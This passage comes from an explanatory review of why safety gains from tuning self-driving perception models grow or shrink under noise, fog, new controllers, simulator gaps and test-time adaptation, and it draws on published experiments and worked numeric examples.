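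As in the fog test by Fan and colleagues, the gain grew mainly because the base model got much worse. The small gain without noise also inflates the ratio. Still, the prediction model prevented most of the extra violations in these scenes. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that the other algorithms followed a similar pattern, with higher rewards and lower costs at low to moderate noise. This makes it less likely that the safer policies just stopped moving. Without noise, however, CPO with the prediction model reached its destination in 82% of drives, compared with 88% for the base policy, and the researchers describe it as more conservative.

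The paper suggests that the predictions steady the policy. With them, the policy's steering and acceleration changed less between clean and noisy readings, especially at the higher of two noise levels. But the prediction model seems to receive the same noisy readings as the policy, so it is not obvious why its output should be more reliable. A useful control would be a policy whose extra input is the same size but contains predictions unrelated to safety. If that policy resisted noise equally well, the content of the safety predictions would not be the cause.

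The noise is also unlike most real lidar problems. Readings from 0 to 1 represent a range of 50 metres, so the two noise levels in that comparison, 0.01 and 0.1, correspond to typical errors of 0.5 and 5 metres. A working automotive lidar is usually accurate to a few centimetres. Fog mostly removes distant points and adds false ones nearby, which makes the road ahead look falsely clear or blocked. Random errors in 120 readings partly cancel out, but averaging can't recover a pedestrian missing from the readings. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested only this type of noise and call for tests with more realistic faults.

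## Why do safety gains shrink in new conditions, and what preserves them?

The safety gain grew in the fog test by Fan and colleagues and in the noisy-lidar test by Keswani and Bhattacharyya, but gains can also shrink for at least three reasons. Fine-tuning can damage general abilities that the model learned earlier. The safety signal may suit only the planner and controller that helped produce it. The model may learn quirks of the simulator. Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these reduces a safety-tuned perception model's gain, so the evidence comes from image classifiers, ordinary detectors and whole driving systems.

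### How fine-tuning can damage general features

Most perception models start with pretraining on a large and varied collection of images. Their early layers learn features, such as edges and body shapes, and their output layers combine these features into an answer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how further training on a narrower dataset can spoil these features for other images. They prove it for a very simple network, and an invented example with one output shows the steps:

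output = v × (b₁ × x₁ + b₂ × x₂)

Here x₁ is a cue in clear images that a pedestrian is present, and x₂ is a cue for the same thing in fog. The output should be 1 when either cue is present. After pretraining, the features are correct (b₁ = b₂ = 1), but the output layer v is new and starts at 0.

Fine-tuning uses only clear images, where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Each training step changes v and b₁, because both affect the error, but not b₂, because it is multiplied by zero. Training stops when v × b₁ = 1, and if the steps are very small, this happens at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The network now has no error on clear images, but its output for a pedestrian in fog is v × b₂ = 0.79.

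Stopping earlier doesn't help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 0.79 and never gets close to 1. Training the output layer first does help, because with b₁ fixed at 1, v has to rise to 1, which is also the correct value for fog. When the early layers are then unfrozen, there is no error left to correct, so they don't change.

A safety-tuned detector usually starts with a trained output layer, so this cause of damage should be weaker. Uneven changes can still reduce the safety gain. If v, b₁ and b₂ all start at 1 and the safety signal requires a 20% stronger response to pedestrians in clear images, tuning raises v and b₁ to 1.095 each, which gives the required 1.2 in clear weather. In fog the response rises only to 1.095, so less than half of the improvement carries over. Tuning v alone would carry over all of it, but only because the example assumes that the same correction is right for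 both kinds of weather.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning on ten tests with shifted images.

| Layers trained | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The largest difference came from classifiers trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Training all layers at once gave 55.5% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for training the output layer first. But on two test sets that closely copy the training data, training all layers beat training only the output layer. A test in conditions similar to training could therefore favour the method that does worse after a large change.

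The experiments also support the proposed mechanism, though less strongly. On one dataset, fine-tuning all layers moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of shifted images. Training the output layer first reduced both movements by a factor of almost 20.

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues tracked classifiers during training and measured how far their accuracy on shifted images exceeded what their accuracy on ordinary images would predict. For pretrained models, this advantage grew, peaked and then faded, even while accuracy on both kinds of image was still rising. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained only the last layer, and none of the fixes they tried kept a large advantage at high accuracy.

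This conflicts less than it seems to with the benefit of training only the output layer, because two of the four shifted test sets were the close copies on which Kumar and colleagues also found no such benefit. On the other two, which differ more from the training images, some of the advantage remained at the end of training. These results are a reason to save several versions during safety tuning and test each in new conditions, since the last version may not have the largest gain there.

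### The same problem in detectors

In *Mind the Backbone*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests on object detectors. They divided each detector into a backbone, which extracts image features, and a decoder, which uses those features to detect objects. For the street tests, they trained on 2,965 images from Cityscapes and tested on images with artificial fog and on BDD, another driving dataset.

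They also tried a penalty for moving the backbone's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, away from their original values:

total loss = detection loss + λ × sum of (new weight − original weight)²

A larger λ keeps the backbone closer to its pretrained state. The decoder has no penalty, so it can still adapt. In the pedestrian example, a strong penalty on b₁ would shift most of the change to v, and the correction would then carry over to fog. The main experiments also scale each weight's penalty according to how strongly training pushes that weight to change, but the unscaled penalty worked about as well.

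| Training | ResNet50: clear | ResNet50: fog | ResNet50: BDD | ConvNeXt: clear | ConvNeXt: fog | ConvNeXt: BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder only | 28.3 | 13.9 | 7.7 | 31.1 | 14.7 | 7.8 |
| Everything at once | 33.5 | 12.8 | 5.1 | 35.8 | 18.1 | 9.7 |
| Decoder first, then everything | 34.7 | 14.8 | 5.5 | 37.1 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| Decoder first, then everything with the penalty | 34.5 | 19.3 | 9.6 | 37.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 |

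The figures are average precision for outlining objects, and ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are two types of backbone. With ResNet50, training everything at once gave higher accuracy than training the decoder alone in clear images, but lower accuracy in fog and on BDD. Adding the penalty to decoder-first training raised accuracy in fog from 14.8 to 19.3, with almost no loss in clear images. ConvNeXt improved with full training in all three conditions, and the penalty added little.

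The benefit of training the decoder first is less certain. Those versions had the decoder-only stage in addition to the full training, so some of their advantage may come from training for longer. The comparison with and without the penalty doesn't have this problem.

To try to predict which backbones full training would harm, Saito and colleagues measured how strongly training pulls on a backbone's weights relative to their size. On everyday photographs, this measure was 1.34 for ResNet50 and 0.06 for a third backbone, EfficientNet. Full training lowered ResNet50's accuracy on comic drawings from 15.7 to 7.5 but raised EfficientNet's from 12.6 to 17.1. On street images, however, EfficientNet also lost some accuracy in fog and on BDD, so a low value on one dataset does not guarantee that full training will be harmless on another.

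Altering the training images helped more in fog than protecting the backbone. With ConvNeXt, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 18.1 in fog. Protecting the backbone with decoder-first training, the penalty and a small extra module raised this to 21.5, while randomly altering the training images raised it to 25.4. Combining the two gave 27.1, which suggests that they partly complement each other. The gain from altered images agrees with the benefit Lambertenghi and colleagues found from training on degraded images.

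### Mixing old and new weights

Another remedy takes effect after tuning. It averages each weight in the tuned model with the same weight in the original:

mixed weight = (1 − a) × original weight + a × tuned weight

The result ranges from the original model when a is 0 to the tuned model when a is 1. Saito and colleagues mention this method, which comes from research on image classifiers, but did not try it on detectors. It needs no further training, so an experimenter can quickly produce versions with several values of a. Each version still needs driving tests, because applying half of each weight change in a deep network won't necessarily produce half the effect.

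All of these remedies keep the tuned model close to the original, so they can limit the safety gain as well as the damage. If a is 0, the model loses nothing but gains no safety in any condition. Suppose full tuning gives a gain of 2 points in clear weather and −0.5 in fog, while an equal mix gives 1.5 and 1. The mix is worse in clear weather but better for a car that may drive in fog. Choosing a or λ on the final driving tests would make the chosen version look better than it is, so the experimenter should use a separate set of tests.

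The detector results also come from 2023 and measure only accuracy. The obvious next experiment is to repeat Fan and colleagues' safety tuning with and without a weight penalty, to test whether the rules-only version did well in fog because it had changed less.

### A new controller can make different errors dangerous

Even when fine-tuning leaves the general features intact, the resulting safety gain can depend on the rest of the vehicle. For example, two cars with different controllers might each be travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian. The early-braking controller starts braking at 3 m/s² when the reported distance is 20 metres. The late-braking controller waits until the reported distance is 8 metres, then brakes at 8 m/s².

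| Perception error | Early-braking controller | Late-braking controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops 3.3 m short | Stops 1.75 m short |
| Pedestrian missed until 12 m away | Hits at 19 km/h | Stops 1.75 m short |
| Pedestrian reported 2 m too far away | Stops 1.3 m short | Hits at 7 km/h |

A late detection is dangerous only for the early-braking controller, because it brakes too gently to make up for the lost distance. The late-braking controller has less than 2 metres to spare, so it is the only one for which a 2-metre error is dangerous.

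If the early-braking controller produces the safety signal, late detections cause crashes and distance errors don't. Tuning will therefore reduce late detections and may allow more distance errors. Suppose each error occurs in 4% of the base model's drives, and tuning cuts late detections to 1% but raises distance errors to 5%. With the early-braking controller, collisions fall from 4% to 1%. With the late-braking controller and the same roads, weather and detector, collisions rise from 4% to 5%, a retained gain of −0.33.

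A change in the vehicle or road can also shrink the safety gain. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the late-braking controller hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h even with perfect perception. Neither the base model nor the tuned one can prevent that crash, so the safety gain here is zero.

In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) provide indirect evidence that planners react differently to the same errors. They fed the output of one perception and prediction system into two planners, a simple car-following program and a learned planner that could also change lanes. They then replaced that output with the true positions and future movements of all road users.

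With this perfect information, the learned planner still collided in 58.2% of the scenes where it had collided before, compared with 32.4% for the car-following program. Removing errors in perception and prediction therefore prevented about two thirds of the car-following program's collisions, but only about two fifths of the learned planner's. The same errors shifted the car-following program's planned position after three seconds by 25 centimetres on average, compared with 9.5 centimetres for the learned planner.

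The study shows that removing the same errors can help one planner much more than another. Seyam and colleagues' test of transfer between planners suggests the same. However, the study can't separate perception errors from errors in predicting movement, and neither planner had a safety-tuned detector.

One remedy is to produce the safety signal with several controllers. In the example, a signal from both controllers would penalise late detections and distance errors. The detector might then reduce each error less than if it specialised, but the gain would be less likely to reverse. Methods that calculate risk in advance, such as the risk function of Corso and colleagues, would need a separate calculation for each controller. EC-IoU needs no controller, but it can't give extra weight to the errors that a particular vehicle handles badly.

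Whatever the training method, a manufacturer that replaces a planner or controller should remeasure the safety gain with the four-cell design, using the old and new versions as the two conditions.

### Learning the simulator instead of the street

Simulated images contain regularities that real ones lack. If a simulator draws a sharp, dark shadow under every pedestrian, a detector can reduce its violations by learning to look for the shadow. It will keep this advantage on any new map in the same simulator, but lose it on a real street under an overcast sky, where the shadow is missing. Testing on a held-out map in the same simulator can't reveal this problem, however many drives the test includes.

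The simulator can also distort the safety signal. If its brakes respond faster than a real car's, some late detections that would cause real crashes will be harmless in simulation. Tuning will then teach the detector the wrong priorities, even if the images look realistic.

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared tests of a small physical vehicle with tests of its digital twin, a detailed software copy. The results differed in important ways even though the copy was faithful. For some kinds of test, the simulated outcome matched the physical one, and for others, the driving model's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict the physical outcome. This supports checking each kind of test separately before relying on it. The study did not compare a safety-tuned model with its base model, so a safety gain could transfer better or worse than individual outcomes do.

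If the tuned model relies on something that exists only in the simulator, its safety gain could disappear on real roads, even though the simulator predicts the base model's crashes quite well. Validating a simulator with the base model alone is therefore not enough.

Lambertenghi and colleagues found that the same change to the images could affect one driving network very differently in two simulators, which is another reason for caution. Their later tests on a real car gave more encouraging results for artificial training images. In those tests, however, they added the artificial effects to real camera images, which may be safer than training on fully simulated scenes.

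Newer simulators that reconstruct recorded streets should reduce the visual gap between simulation and reality, but they introduce their own errors, such as HUGSIM's inaccurate vehicle outlines. The safety gain may persist if these errors affect the base and tuned models equally, but they will affect one model more if it drives closer to other vehicles.

Tests can also avoid unrealistic images by simulating the perception system's errors without images. In the same study, Wong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the errors of a real perception and prediction system, using only a map and the true positions of road users. The imitated errors caused collisions in about 74% of the scenes in which each of the two planners collided when using the real system's output. With perfect information, the figures were 58% for one planner and 32% for the other. Simple random errors reproduced more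 than 90% of the collisions, but about two thirds of the learned planner's collisions with random errors were false alarms that did not occur with the real system's output (calculated from the published figures).

Randomly varying the lighting, textures and camera settings during tuning makes it harder for a detector to rely on any one feature of the simulator. A penalty on changing the weights may also help, because it keeps the backbone closer to what it learned from real images. To test these remedies, the experimenter can run both models in the original simulator and in a second one that serves as the new condition. Agreement between the simulators is reassuring only if they use different graphics and physics. Where they disagree, a smaller set of drives on a test track can check the results.

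### Adapting the model while it drives

The remedies so far apply before the car sets off. Test-time adaptation instead keeps updating some of the model's weights while the car is driving. It has no labels, so it relies on signals the model can compute itself.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, use two such signals. The first is the entropy of each detection, which measures uncertainty. If q is the model's confidence that an object is present:

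entropy = −q × log(q) − (1 − q) × log(1 − q)

Entropy is highest at q = 0.5 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1, so reducing it makes the model more decisive. The second signal compares the car's actual position with the position the previous plan predicted. A large gap suggests that something is wrong with the model's view of the scene.

After each new frame, the method proposes a small change to the scaling of selected layers and limits how far the weights can move from their recent average. It then recomputes the previous plan with the changed weights and keeps the change only if the predicted position gets closer to the real one. The paper reports that the method adjusts only about 0.01% of a model's weights. The adjustment takes an average of 20 milliseconds per frame.

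Fang and colleagues tested the method on six driving systems with artificial fog at the highest of five severities. They report how much of the damage the adaptation reversed:

recovery = (result in fog − result after adaptation) / (result in fog − result in clear images)

On average, adaptation recovered 57.6% of the increase in path error but only 23.3% of the increase in planned collisions.

| System | Path error in fog, before → after | Recovered | Planned collisions in fog, before → after | Recovered |
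|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 5.77 → 3.78 m | 79.9% | 5.38% → 3.15% | 59.2% |
| UniAD | 1.03 → 1.00 m | 33.3% | 0.32% → 0.31% | 33.3% |
| DistillDrive | 0.63 → 0.61 m | 40.0% | 0.12% → 0.11% | 20.0% |
| SparseDrive | 0.63 → 0.62 m | 21.1% | 0.12% → 0.11% | 25.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.62 → 0.58 m | 80.0% | 0.12% → 0.12% | 0.0% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.64 → 0.63 m | 91.1% | 0.36% → 0.35% | 2.4% |

The averages make the benefit look larger than it was. Only ST-P3, the system most affected by the severe artificial fog, had a substantial fall in planned collisions. In the other five systems, the rate fell by about 0.01 percentage points or not at all, but such a small change can count as a recovery of 20% or 30% because the fog had barely raised the rate.

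### Why collisions recover less than path error

The position signal rewards a plan for matching the car's own movement and does not account for other road users. CoIRL-AD has no suitable perception output, so it adapts with this signal alone. It recovered 91% of its path error but only 2% of its collisions.

An experiment with UniAD under severe image noise shows the same trade-off. The position signal alone reduced path error but raised planned collisions from 0.95% without adaptation to 0.99%. The entropy signal alone lowered collisions to 0.83% but hardly changed path error. Using both signals reduced path error and lowered collisions to 0.72%. Someone who measured only path error would have judged the position signal alone an improvement, even though it slightly increased collisions.

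These tests are open loop, which probably makes the position signal look more useful than it would be on the road. If the recorded human driver brakes for a pedestrian the model missed, the gap between the model's plan and the car's movement reveals the error. When the model is driving, the car follows the model's own plan, so if the model misses the pedestrian and continues at full speed, the plan and the movement match and the signal doesn't reveal the error.

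Fang and colleagues also tested five systems in closed loop on ten CARLA routes, with and without severe image noise. Collisions occurred in 18 of 50 runs with clean images, 33 with noise, and 28 with noise and adaptation. Adaptation eliminated 5 of the 15 additional runs with collisions. TransFuser++ accounted for three of those five, and two systems showed no change. When several settings were available, the researchers reported the one with the best driving score, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

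Adaptation can also help in a new city without any added degradation. A SparseDrive model trained only in Boston had a planned-collision rate of 0.45% in one district of Singapore, which adaptation lowered to 0.25%. In two other districts the rate fell by 0.04 percentage points. But adaptation takes time to work, so a car that suddenly enters fog gets no help at first, when it may need it most. The study found no recovery in the first five frames of a scene. At the dataset's usual two labelled frames per second, that is about 2.5 seconds, or 25 metres at 10 metres per second.

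### When adaptation does harm

Some methods adapt the model's normalisation layers. Batch normalisation subtracts an average from each value and divides by the typical spread, using statistics stored during training. In fog, these statistics no longer match the image. If the stored average is 100 and the spread is 40, a coat with a value of 40 and a road with a value of 100 become −1.5 and 0 in clear air, a difference of 1.5. In fog, the same coat and road might have values of 164 and 178, which become 1.6 and 1.95, a difference of 0.35. Using the foggy image's own average of 175 and spread of 10 would make the difference 1.4.

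But a single image's average and spread depend on what is in the scene as well as on the weather. If a dark lorry fills half the image, they will reflect the lorry, and the correction will distort everything else. *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that had to adapt to one image at a time, using the multi-camera detector BEVFormer. The table gives BEVFormer's nuScenes detection score, averaged over three severities.

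| Method | Low light | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.321 | 0.480 | 0.333 |
| AdaBN | 0.077 | 0.133 | 0.128 |
| ReviseBN | 0.263 | 0.418 | 0.356 |
| LearnableBN | 0.367 | 0.482 | 0.394 |

AdaBN and ReviseBN are older methods that change the normalisation statistics. AdaBN made the detector almost useless in all three conditions. ReviseBN helped with motion blur on average but made detection worse in low light and fog. Liao, Qi and colleagues explain that ReviseBN hurts when the new images are close to the training data. This fits the motion blur results, where ReviseBN lowered the score at the mildest severity and raised it at the worst, but not the low light results, where it hurt even at the worst severity.

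Their own method, LearnableBN, mixes the stored and current statistics:

average used = (1 − φ) × stored average + φ × average of the current image

Each layer has its own φ, which starts close to zero, so the detector at first behaves almost as it did before. The method adjusts φ to make the detector more confident about object types and overlapping boxes for the same object agree more closely. It adapts slowly at first and then faster, using only images on which the two stages make similar predictions.

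LearnableBN avoided most of the harm, but it barely helped in fog and slightly lowered the score in overly bright images, from 0.491 to 0.484. The study measured only detection, not collisions.

The same method can also help one detector and harm another. TENT, which adapts a model by reducing the entropy of its predictions, lowered BEVFormer's score in low light from 0.321 to 0.207. With a single-camera detector on another dataset, it raised average precision for pedestrians in fog from 2.25 to 9.91. That detector had been finding almost no pedestrians, so its score could rise much more than it could fall.

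Adaptation that rewards confidence could undo safety tuning. Suppose a planner responds to objects reported with a confidence of at least 0.3, and safety tuning has raised the confidence for a barely visible pedestrian from 0.2 to 0.4. Reducing entropy pushes any confidence below 0.5 towards zero. After a few adjustments, the pedestrian's confidence could drop below 0.3, and the planner would stop responding to the pedestrian even though entropy had fallen as intended. Testing for this would require running the base and tuned detectors in the same fog, each with and without adaptation. If only the tuned detector adapts, the experiment can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of safety tuning.
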